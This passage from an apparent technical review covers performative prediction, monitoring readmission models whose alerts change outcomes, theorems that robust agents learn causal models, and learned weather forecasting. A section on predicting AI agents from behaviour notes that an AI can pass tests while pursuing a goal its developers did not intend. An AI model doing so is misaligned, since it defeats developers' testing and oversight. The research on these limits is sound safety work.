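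Retraining settles in this example because outcomes respond gradually to predictions. With a 50% threshold for follow-up, the estimates would alternate between 60% and 30% forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters, where movement is the average distance cases would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β is the most that its slope can change per unit of change in the parameters or the data. In the example, which uses squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε must be below 1. It is 0.3, because raising the prediction by 10 points lowers the return rate by 3. Each round of retraining therefore cuts the distance to the stable model to 30% of what it was. With the threshold, a tiny change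 in the prediction around 50% moves the return rate by 30 points, so no finite ε is large enough. Perdomo and colleagues also found that retraining may never settle if any one of their conditions fails.

A stable model need not be optimal, meaning that another model may have a lower prediction error. "Performative Prediction" illustrates this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. A prediction of 75% is stable, because it makes the chance of heads 75%, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A prediction of 83.3% is too high, because it makes the chance only 76.7%, but its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggeration makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. Since "optimal" refers only to prediction error, an optimal model can still lead to bad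 outcomes. A bank could in principle reduce its errors by charging risky borrowers so much interest that they were sure to default.

When predictions have only a weak effect on outcomes, stable and optimal models have similar parameters. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the parameters differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When the effect is stronger, retraining can converge to the model with the highest performative risk, as in an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021).

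The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails in a hospital if the patients change for other reasons or clinicians come to trust the model more. Hospitals need ways to check a model while these changes are happening.

### Learning from untreated patients

A hospital that wants to know whether its model is still accurate needs to estimate how many flagged patients would have returned without follow-up. Flagged patients who did not receive it provide some evidence, but clinicians will usually have chosen them because they seemed healthier. Suppose the 100 flagged patients include 50 who are frail, and clinicians follow up only some of each group:

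| | Frail (50) | Others (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without follow-up | 80% | 40% |
| Followed up | 40 | 20 |
| Not followed up | 10 | 30 |
| Of those not followed up, returned | 8 | 12 |

The true risk without follow-up is 60%, but only 20 of the 40 untreated patients (50%) returned. Inverse probability weighting corrects this by weighting each untreated patient by 1 divided by their chance of going untreated. Frail patients had a 20% chance, so each counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The others had a 60% chance, so each counts 1/0.6 = 1.67 times. Eight frail patients and 12 others returned, so the weighted number of returns is 8 × 5 + 12 × 1.67 = 60 out of 100, which matches the true risk.

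Weighting relies on two of the assumptions behind prediction under intervention. Exchangeability means that there are no unrecorded reasons for treatment that are related to risk, and positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. Clinicians who trust the model may treat nearly everyone it rates as high-risk, which threatens positivity. If they followed up 49 of the 50 frail patients, the one left out would count 50 times, and if they followed up all 50, there would be no untreated frail patients to weight.

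Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that a hospital can sometimes monitor untreated patients without weights if it checks calibration instead of overall accuracy. It checks whether untreated patients with a given predicted risk still have the outcome as often as before. This is valid under exchangeability, and also when clinicians' choices are biased, as long as the bias stays constant. Suppose 40% of patients with a certain score would return without treatment, but only 30% of those clinicians leave untreated do. If that 10-point gap stays constant, a rise from 30% to 45% among the untreated means that the whole group's risk without treatment has also risen by 15 points.

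The gap may not stay constant. Feng and colleagues point to TREWS, a sepsis warning system, where clinicians' responses to alerts depended on their earlier experience with it. In one simulation, clinicians began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model went wrong, and the method's power to detect the fault dropped by 30%. In another, clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the risks then changed mainly among the highest-risk patients, the method took much longer to raise an alarm, because hardly any of those patients remained untreated.

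Retraining also delays alarms. After a large simulated change, the typical alarm came 80 patients later for a retrained model than for a fixed one. After a small change, fewer than half of the simulations produced an alarm, often because retraining had corrected the calibration first. The lack of an alarm is welcome in those cases, but only if the hospital uses separate patients for retraining and monitoring, as Feng and colleagues require.

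They also tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. Monitoring started in December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May. The pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, the virus had affected many people's health, and the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. The chart could not show which of these was responsible. No clinician had used the model, so this test doesn't show how well the method works when clinicians respond to predictions.

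### Three ways to monitor a readmission model

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares methods for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The model estimates each patient's risk if they are discharged with a follow-up appointment after five days and if they are discharged without one. The clinician sees both estimates and chooses between the two options.

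They considered three criteria that a hospital could monitor:

1. **Average performance.** Among patients whom the model predicts will return under a given option, the share who would do so stays above a set level. The same applies to the share of correct predictions among patients whom the model predicts will not return.
2. **Performance in subgroups.** Both shares stay above set levels in each of several groups chosen beforehand.
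3. **Overconfidence.** For no kind of patient is the predicted risk more extreme than the true risk by more than a tolerance. With a tolerance of 2 points, a prediction of 90% fails if the true risk is below 88%.

A hospital can check each criterion with ordinary records or with randomised data. Randomising here means assigning the follow-up itself by chance, with known probabilities that may favour the option the model recommends. The assumptions differ:

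| Criterion | Randomised follow-up | Clinicians choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance, or performance in subgroups | Positivity | Positivity and exchangeability, plus a preliminary period to learn how clinicians choose |
| Overconfidence | None | Exchangeability |

The check for overconfidence compares each outcome with the prediction for the option the patient received, so it needs no weights and requires fewer assumptions. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because an alarm may mean that the model has become worse or that it was never well calibrated for some small group.

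The team then simulated 12 kinds of change, each starting after 500 patients. The true risks under one of the two options moved by 10 or 20 points for all patients, for a subgroup the hospital was monitoring, or for a subgroup that only partly matched a monitored one. The team set the alarm limits to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

A chart that ignored the effect of treatment performed inconsistently. It detected the change faster than any other chart when the change affected every patient, but was one of the slowest in some other settings. Its speed doesn't show that it was a better chart, because the measured precision had already dropped when clinicians started using the model, before anything went wrong. Such a chart can give too many false alarms or too few.

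Among the methods that adjusted for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected few patients. Which of the other two checks ranked higher depended on how widespread the change was and whether it fell within a monitored subgroup.

Randomisation did not consistently speed up detection. It gave more patients a follow-up appointment, which sped up detection of changes affecting patients with an appointment but slowed detection of changes affecting patients without one. For the overconfidence check, randomised and ordinary data gave similar results. Feng and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence with ordinary data is a reasonable choice for this model, although the hospital might have to recalibrate the model first.

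That conclusion depends on exchangeability, which the simulation guaranteed because its clinicians based their choices only on the model's predictions. A real clinician may arrange follow-up because a patient seems confused or lives alone, which the records may not mention. The simulation doesn't show how far such choices would mislead the hospital, and of the two data sources, only the randomised data protects against them.

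### Correcting the measured precision

An alarm shows that a model has probably changed but not by how much. Ansari and colleagues' method estimates the model's performance directly, by working out what would have happened without the model. The corrected precision is

measured precision − (model's effect on the outcome rate) / (share of patients flagged).

The model's effect is the change it causes in the outcome rate among all patients. It is estimated as the treatment's effect on those treated now, multiplied by the share of patients treated now, minus the same product for the period before release. In the example at the start, follow-up lowers risk by 30 percentage points, 10% of all patients now receive it, and nobody received it before release. The model's effect is therefore −30 × 0.1 = −3 points, and the corrected precision is 30% − (−3%)/0.1 = 60%.

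In simulations of a million patients, the uncorrected precision was about 65% below its true value when the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values, even when something else, such as a new laboratory test, also led clinicians to treat more patients. But the simulated clinicians never acted on unrecorded signs of risk, so these results show only that the formula works when its assumptions hold.

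The correction's accuracy depends on the estimate of the treatment's effect. If follow-up lowers risk by 20 points but the hospital estimates 30, the corrected precision will be 60% instead of the true 50%. If the bias in the estimated effect is the same before and after release, the resulting error is proportional to the number of extra treatments per alert. This error almost disappears when the model cannot increase the number of treatments, as in an intensive care unit that is always full. The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a single prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences clinicians only through its alerts.

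### Withholding the prediction at random

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by hiding the predictions for a small random group of patients. The model still scores them, but clinicians treat them as they would without it. If 60% of the flagged patients in this group return, the model's predictions are still accurate for usual care, no matter how well follow-up works for the other patients.

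Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call such a group a holdout set and propose training each new version of the model on it. The hospital hides the predictions for patients in this group, which distinguishes it from held-out data. They use the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, so a model retrained on all women would underestimate the risk for similar women. Women in the holdout set would receive the best care available without a score.

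Patients who had a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute for patients without scores, because clinicians chose which patients to leave untreated. Clinicians may also apply what they learn from the model to patients without scores, as in a trial that randomises individual patients. Assigning some clinicians only to patients without scores can help.

The size of the group involves a trade-off. Let N be the number of patients, n the number without scores, k₁ the average harm to a patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average harm to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n cases. The total harm is

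k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Suppose N = 10,000, k₁ = 0.1 and k₂(n) = 0.07 + 3/n. With 100 patients in the holdout set, the model is too poor to help and the total is 1,000, the same as with no model. The total reaches its minimum of 757 with 1,000 patients in the holdout set. With 5,000, it rises to 853 because too many patients go without scores.

Monitoring alone requires fewer patients than training. To measure a precision of 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs about 92 flagged patients whose predictions it has hidden. If it hides 5% of predictions, it must wait until the model has flagged about 1,850 patients.

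Ansari and colleagues object that withholding predictions becomes unethical once clinicians rely on a model, because patients without predictions may be at greater risk or receive less than their share of care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to withhold predictions also harms patients, since a model that can't be updated properly gives everyone worse predictions, whereas a holdout set leaves only one group without them. They proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm under a well-designed holdout scheme grows only in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. If the model is never updated, or is retrained on treated patients, the harm grows at least in proportion to N. With eight times as many patients, the harm would be about four times as large with the holdout scheme and at least eight times as large without it.

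They concede that this argument fails where it would be unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. It is easiest to accept for conditions that are not life-threatening and that clinicians already identify well, such as tooth decay. Because the argument is based on total harm across patients, it is a better response to the objection about total harm than to the one about fairness. Patients without predictions may lose nothing while nobody knows whether a model helps, but once a trial has shown that the predictions save lives, the hospital would be asking some patients to accept a known risk for the benefit of later ones.

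### Separating the model's effect from outside change

Hiding predictions from clinicians for a random group of patients also helps to explain a fall in accuracy. Suppose the return rate among flagged patients in this group falls from 60% to 50%, while the rate among flagged patients whose predictions are shown is 25%. Something other than the predictions caused the 10-point fall, because clinicians never saw them for this group. The 25-point difference between the groups is the effect of showing the predictions.

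Without such a group, a hospital can track treatments and outcomes alongside accuracy. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, recommend measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. In the opening example, precision halved while follow-up increased and total readmissions fell from 105 to 75 per 1,000 patients, which suggests success. If precision had halved with no change in follow-up, a change in the patients or the data would be a more likely explanation. These patterns are not conclusive, because outcomes can also improve for unrelated reasons. Ansari and colleagues add that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians ignore an accurate model or have no effective treatment.

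Tracking outcomes can also be slow. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests watching an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as 5-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the wait, but treatment can change the earlier outcome too.

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, developed a test for drift that a model causes itself. Their CheckerBoard method has three steps:

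1. Divide the possible inputs into groups and give every case in a group the same forced prediction, whatever the model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, swap the predictions between groups, and keep alternating.
2. Measure whether each type of case becomes more or less common during each period.
3. Test whether these changes differ between the periods with one forced prediction and those with the other.

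Drift from outside causes should not follow the alternating pattern, so a difference between the alternating periods suggests that the predictions are causing the change. In simulations of 100,000 cases, longer periods made detection more likely, while weak effects combined with short periods often went undetected. When the predictions caused no drift, the method still reported that they did in up to 20% of runs, depending on the settings, even though each test used a significance level of 1%.

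The method suits a spam filter better than a hospital. It deliberately gives some cases the wrong prediction, which could deny a patient treatment. It also tests for changes in which cases arrive, such as spammers sending more messages like those that got through. In a hospital, follow-up care changes what happens to patients after the prediction, so the test could miss the effect of that care entirely.

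*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, 2026) classifies drift by which part of the causal system has changed, such as an outside influence, a confounder or the process that produces the outcome. In simulations, these changes produced distinct patterns in the data and in the model's performance. Such patterns may help investigators choose between explanations, but building the simulations required specifying the causal structure first.

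### Knowing how a prediction reaches the outcome

Monitoring a model that changes outcomes requires some causal knowledge, but much less than a full explanation of the outcome. To recover the true precision of 60%, the hospital had to know that a flag leads to follow-up and that follow-up halves the risk, but not why patients fall ill again after discharge. If it hides the predictions for a random group of patients, it doesn't even need to know how well follow-up works.

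A hospital also needs to know how predictions can affect its records other than by prompting helpful follow-up. Feng and colleagues list several examples for readmission models. Clinicians may use the model only for difficult cases. Insurers may pay for different treatments depending on the predicted risk. Emergency department staff may be more willing to readmit a patient the model has labelled high-risk, which makes the prediction come true without any change in the patient's health. In this last case, the measured precision is too high, and correcting only for the benefits of follow-up would raise it further.

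## Does reliable prediction under change require a causal model?

Monitoring can show that a model has become inaccurate after a change, but a model that stayed accurate through every change would not need repair. Such a model would have to predict correctly under new conditions, and past data are often equally consistent with several different predictions for those conditions.

Suppose a machine has two warning lights, X and Y. Each is lit in half of the readings, and they are both lit or both dark in 90% of them. X might control Y through a slightly unreliable circuit, or Y might control X the same way. The readings have the same distribution in either case, so an engineer can't tell which light controls the other by collecting more of them. But if the engineer switches X on by hand, Y will be lit with probability 0.9 if X controls Y, and 0.5 if Y controls X.

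The causal direction also matters to someone who only wants to predict Y. Before any change, Y is lit in 10% of the readings in which X is dark. Later, X is lit 82% of the time instead of 50%. If X controls Y and only X's own behaviour has changed, the 10% figure still holds (covariate shift). If Y controls X, X may be lit more often because Y is now lit 90% of the time. Y is then lit in half of the readings in which X is dark (label shift), so a model's old estimate of 10% is far too low.

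The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, generalises the example. It distinguishes three levels of question: what people will observe, what will happen if someone intervenes, and what would have happened in the same case if someone had acted differently. For almost every system, complete knowledge of what people observe is not enough to answer every question about interventions. Extra assumptions can make some of those questions answerable. The calculation that home visits reduce readmissions, for example, assumed that frailty was the only confounder.

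### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

The causal hierarchy theorem leaves open whether a system could cope with change without a causal model. Neural networks exploit many regularities that nobody has written down as causal assumptions, but *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that these are not enough if the system has to cope with a large enough set of changes.

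Their theorems are about agents, meaning anything that chooses decisions to achieve a goal. A predictive model counts as one, with its prediction as the decision. The agent sees some variables in its environment and makes a decision D. It then receives a utility U, a number that depends on the decision and the environment, such as the loss with its sign reversed. A policy is a rule that turns what the agent sees into a decision. The regret of a policy π is its shortfall from the best possible policy π*,

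δ = E[U under π*] − E[U under π].

The changes are local interventions, which alter a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables. The rule might set the variable to 1, add 5 to it, or swap yes and no. A mixture picks among several such rules with chosen probabilities. Richens and Everitt used this kind of change because an experimenter can define it without knowing which variables cause which. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain afterwards.

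They proved three results:

1. If an agent has the best policy for every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility. This includes variables the agent never sees.
2. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate causal model. For small δ, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and it may leave out weak causal links.
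3. Conversely, anyone with the true causal model can work out the best policy after any such change, and an approximate model gives policies with small regret.

The first two results hold for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but never its average. Both results also assume that no single policy is best in every environment, since an agent could follow such a policy without any causal knowledge.

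An agent's choices can reveal a causal link, as the warning lights show. Suppose an agent has to guess whether Y is lit without seeing either light, and scores 1 for a correct guess. An engineer switches X on with probability q, and otherwise switches Y off. If X controls Y, the chance that Y is lit is 0.9q, so the best guess changes from "dark" to "lit" when q passes 5/9. An observer who sees the guess change at q = 5/9 can calculate that Y is lit with probability 0.5 ÷ (5/9) = 0.9 when the engineer switches X on. If Y controls X instead, the chance that Y is lit is only 0.5q, and the agent should guess "dark" for every q below 1.

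An imperfect agent gives a less precise answer. If it may lose up to 0.05 in expected score, its guess could change anywhere between q = 0.528 and q = 0.583, so the observer can only conclude that the probability is between 0.86 and 0.95. If switching X on had raised Y's chance of being lit from 50% to just 52%, the agent's errors could have hidden the link.

The full proof repeats this procedure. It starts with the variables that directly affect the utility, then moves to their causes, and so on.

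Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, so the relationship between symptoms and diseases is somewhat different from that on the old ward. A doctor who can judge these patients' risks well without trial and error must know roughly how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. For the same reason, a medical AI that could do this across all such changes would need equally good causal information.

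### What the theorem assumes

The set of changes covers every variable that matters, including hidden ones, in every combination and proportion. A hospital might only need its readmission model to stay accurate with an older population and a new laboratory test. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes will have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full causal model.

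They also assume that the agent is told which change has occurred. This strengthens their conclusion in one respect, because anything the agent needs to know even with that information, it also needs to know without it. But a post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their own senses, whereas the agent they describe receives the information from outside its world.

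Identifying the change can be difficult even with unlimited data. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) point out in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* that two different interventions can produce the same new distribution. In their example, a fair coin comes to land on one side 75% of the time. With the lights, one fault might turn X on half the times it would have been dark. Another might turn X on every time it would have been dark and off half the times it would have been lit. Either way, X is now lit 75% of the time, so monitoring X alone could not tell the two faults apart. If Y controls X, a lit X means a 63% chance that Y is lit after the first fault, but only 37% after the second.

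Ceriscioli and Mohan propose that a planner assign a probability to each possible change and update these probabilities as observations arrive. The planner needs a causal model to begin with, so their method still depends on causal knowledge to identify changes.

The Alignment Forum post also objects to the term "world model". The theorem shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's choices, not that the agent uses one to make them. A table listing the best decision for every possible change would satisfy the theorem, although it would not look like a causal diagram. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's formal claim, which is only that the policy and the causal model contain equivalent information.

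*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without an explicit causal graph in simulations of groups of agents, using matched training data. When the models could observe the whole environment, both kinds had similar errors in unfamiliar conditions. The graph helped when they could observe only part of the environment or when its layout changed. A model may therefore get enough causal information from its data without being given a graph, at least when nothing important is hidden.

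### Decisions that change the environment

The original theorems also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. This assumption holds for a weather forecast, but not for a readmission estimate that leads to follow-up care.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to decisions that do have such effects. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of a sprinkler controller that aims to keep grass wet without wasting water. Switching on the sprinkler wets the grass, and the wetness of the grass affects the utility.

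The workshop version of the proof needs more information than the original. The observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects and with what probabilities, so the method recovers only the rest of the causal model. For a readmission model, what the observer must already know would include how follow-up affects patients, which is what the hospital most needs to learn. The workshop version also requires perfect policies and leaves nearly perfect ones to later work.

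In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered agents that can observe their whole environment and pursue goals that take several steps, such as a robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer. To find out what the agent knows about an action, an observer offers it a choice of two goals: perform the action n times and succeed at most k times, or perform it n times and succeed more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the action works. For example, if n is 100 and the agent switches when k is about 70, the success rate is about 70%.

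Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 50% and δ = 10%, the error is at most about 11 percentage points for goals of 51 steps and 3 points for goals of 501 steps. An agent that can handle long enough goals must therefore have accurate information about its environment, even if it often fails. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such information, since even perfect choices on those goals put no useful bound on the probabilities.

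In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) relaxed the conditions further. In these theorems, the agent only has to do well on average across the tasks, may choose partly at random, and in some versions sees only part of its environment. The conclusions are therefore narrower. To perform well, the agent has to distinguish only the situations that the tasks test. An observer can recover only the effects of interventions. Even a perfect agent's choices do not, in general, reveal what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment.

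### What follows for testing

A developer cannot use these theorems to certify a model, because no finite series of tests can establish that it predicts reliably under every mixture of interventions. A model could pass twenty tests by using a different shortcut for each, then fail the twenty-first. Passing a test is still good evidence that the model predicts reliably under the change tested, which may be the one the developer cares about most.

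The theorems are more useful for ruling out guarantees. If a model's training data and built-in assumptions do not settle whether X causes Y or Y causes X, no training method can guarantee good performance after every change to either variable. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the prediction problem. A developer who promises such robustness should therefore be able to identify the source of the causal information, such as experiments, assumptions about the mechanism, or data collected after a known change. If engineers know that someone altered Y and then see a change in how often X occurs, for instance, they can infer that Y affects X, even without new labels.

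The theorems don't require a model's developers to understand it. The causal information may be spread across millions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could extract it from a sufficiently robust agent and so learn about systems they don't yet understand. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes accurately but, according to one study they cite, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold.

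Extraction would be hard for a large system. Ceriscioli and Mohan's algorithm needs a list of the relevant variables, and with no prior knowledge of the causal links, its running time includes a factor of b²ⁿ for n variables with up to b values each. For 20 yes-or-no variables, that factor is about a trillion. The algorithm also has to query the agent under the full range of interventions, but a hospital usually has a model whose robustness it doubts.

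### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions from Kepler's geometric laws long before Newton explained the orbits by gravity. With Newton's theory, they could also calculate things that Kepler's laws did not cover, such as how strongly the sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits could make the same step from orbits to forces.

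They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in large language models, with 109 million adjustable parameters to predict the next position in each sequence. Its predictions were almost perfect on held-out solar systems, with an R² (the share of the variation in positions that it accounted for) above 0.9999.

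Vafa and colleagues tested what else the network had learned by looking at how it generalised from a small amount of new training. In Newton's theory, a system's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. They created 100 small datasets, each with 100 examples labelled with a simple function of that state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had organised its knowledge around the state, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states. Instead, they often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

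A second test examined directly whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, under which the force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². The researchers gave the network the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. They did this for five random samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). None resembled Newton's law. When they gave a comparison model the true state instead of the sequence of positions, the same search found the correct law in all five samples.

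The simulated planets were so much lighter than their suns that a planet's mass barely affected its orbit, so the network could hardly have learned the mass from the orbit. This may have made the task unfair, but Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by including two force measurements from each test system in the training data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and it did no better. In the law it implied, the force fell exponentially with distance and did not depend on the second mass.

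The strange formulas describe the network's answers to a new question after further training, so they should not be read as laws it was using to predict orbits. A search for a formula will also return one even when the answers follow no simple rule. The comparison model is stronger evidence, because it shows that the new question could be answered from the right information. The result also fits the theorems. All the training sequences came from undisturbed solar systems, so the network never had to predict the effect of changing a mass and could succeed without learning what the masses do. This is a form of underspecification, since many internal rules predict the same orbits.

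Evidence from the board game Othello is more mixed. Richens and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which researchers could read the position of the pieces from the internal numbers of a network trained to predict legal moves. When they altered those numbers, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Vafa and colleagues trained five types of network on Othello, and about 90% or more of the networks' top predictions were legal moves, but the networks generalised poorly to new tasks that depended on the board. When the researchers trained one of the networks to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but still produced a board with the same legal moves. The networks had apparently kept the information that their original task required and represented the rest less accurately.

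Adding physical knowledge to a network can help. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbital data. Their method also needs such knowledge, because a tester must propose a theory before checking whether a network generalises in line with it.

### Predicting an AI agent from its behaviour

The system to be predicted may itself be an AI. Its developers can observe it in tests and want to know what it will do elsewhere. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much developers can infer without inspecting the AI's internal workings.

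They assume that the AI acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the action with the highest expected utility under that model. They call the AI "grounded" if its beliefs about the effects of its decisions match the real effects in the environment where people have observed it. "Beliefs" here means what the causal model implies, with no claim about how the AI thinks.

One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. It aims for as many recoveries as possible, and it has learned their effects correctly in this population:

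| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Unhealthy | 60% | 33% | 33% |

The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The table does not establish that B would be the better choice for them, because it does not show how the 60% with unhealthy blood pressure would respond once the drug had changed it. An unrecorded difference, such as fitness, might explain both their blood pressure and their response to treatment. B's success rate could be anywhere from 40%, if none of these patients recovered, to 100%, if all of them did. A's could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

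An AI will choose B if it predicts that 80% of patients will recover with B and 20% with A, but it will choose A if it predicts 40% with B and 80% with A. Both sets of predictions fit everything the hospital has observed, so the hospital cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose.

Sometimes observers can rule out a decision. Suppose 90% of patients had already had healthy blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among them. B's success rate under the new drug would then be at least 90% and A's at most 55%, so a grounded AI would not choose A. With these recovery rates, observers can rule out A whenever more than two-thirds of patients already have healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. They derived the exact condition for each when someone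 sets variables to known values.

The conclusions become weaker if the AI is less than ideal. In the original example, the AI's expected advantage of B over A could lie anywhere in these ranges, in percentage points:

| Assumption about the AI | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs match the observed effects exactly | −40 | +80 |
| Its beliefs may differ from them by up to 0.1 in total variation, a measure of distance between distributions | −55 | +88 |
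| It pursues its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes | −64 | +82 |
| It pursues a measure with no known relation to recovery | −100 | +100 |

The case in the last row is a serious problem for safety testing, because an AI may do well in tests while pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Unless the developers can assume some relation between that goal and the intended one, the AI's past behaviour does not rule out any behaviour in a new environment.

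The same is true if the AI learns that some variable now behaves differently but nobody can specify how. Data on the new patients' characteristics can narrow the possibilities again, provided the AI uses that data.

Some questions about an AI's beliefs cannot be answered from its behaviour, even in the environment where people have observed it. One definition of fairness requires that the AI would expect the same outcome for a person if they had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues proved that behaviour alone can never show that an AI violates this standard in its own model, or that it comes close to meeting it. Beliefs about harm are somewhat easier to limit. Suppose B harms a patient if they would have recovered with A but not with B. In the treatment example, A cures 40% of patients overall, so a grounded AI can believe that B harms at most 40% of them, and the figure in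 its model could be zero.

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range of models it might have. Causal knowledge, such as evidence that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery, also narrows that range. The hospital's most direct remedy would be a trial of both treatments in patients taking the second drug. If the AI also learned from that trial, the hospital would know the outcome the AI predicted for each treatment and could predict which one it would choose.

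## What does weather forecasting show about predicting without physical equations?

Weather forecasting shows how models without a built-in mechanism perform under changes that actually occur, whereas the theorems on robustness cover every possible change. Physicists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, and forecasting centres have solved them on computers for decades. Neural networks that contain none of these equations now forecast the same heatwaves and hurricanes, so researchers can score both kinds of model on the same events. They can check each forecast within days, and the forecast doesn't affect the weather, even if it persuades people to leave the coast.

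### From past weather to a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs HRES, the physics-based model that researchers usually use as the benchmark. HRES divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 kilometres wide, on 137 levels, and calculates how wind, heat and moisture change in each. It can only approximate anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud.

A learned model replaces this calculation with a neural network. Let x(t) be the state of the atmosphere at time t, meaning the temperature, wind, pressure and so on at about a million points around the globe and at several heights. From about 40 years of past weather, the network learns to take one step forward,

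x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where Δt is often six hours. To forecast five days ahead, the model takes 20 steps, using each output as the next input.

Most developers of learned weather models train them on ERA5, the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) explains that ERA5 combines historical observations with an earlier version of the centre's physics-based model. Observations are patchy, so the model's equations supply part of the training data. The starting state for a forecast usually comes from a similar process. A learned model therefore replaces the equations only in the forecasting step, and its success doesn't show that anyone could have built it without them.

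### Storms missing from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a learned model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an early model, and measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 hurricanes and typhoons, and a quarter of the data. They also made versions of the data with other gaps, trained five networks on each version, and tested all 25 networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

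| Left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, keeping all strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms throughout the tropics | Far too weak |
| Strong storms in the western Pacific only | Some success in the western Pacific |
| Strong storms in the North Atlantic only | Some success in the North Atlantic |

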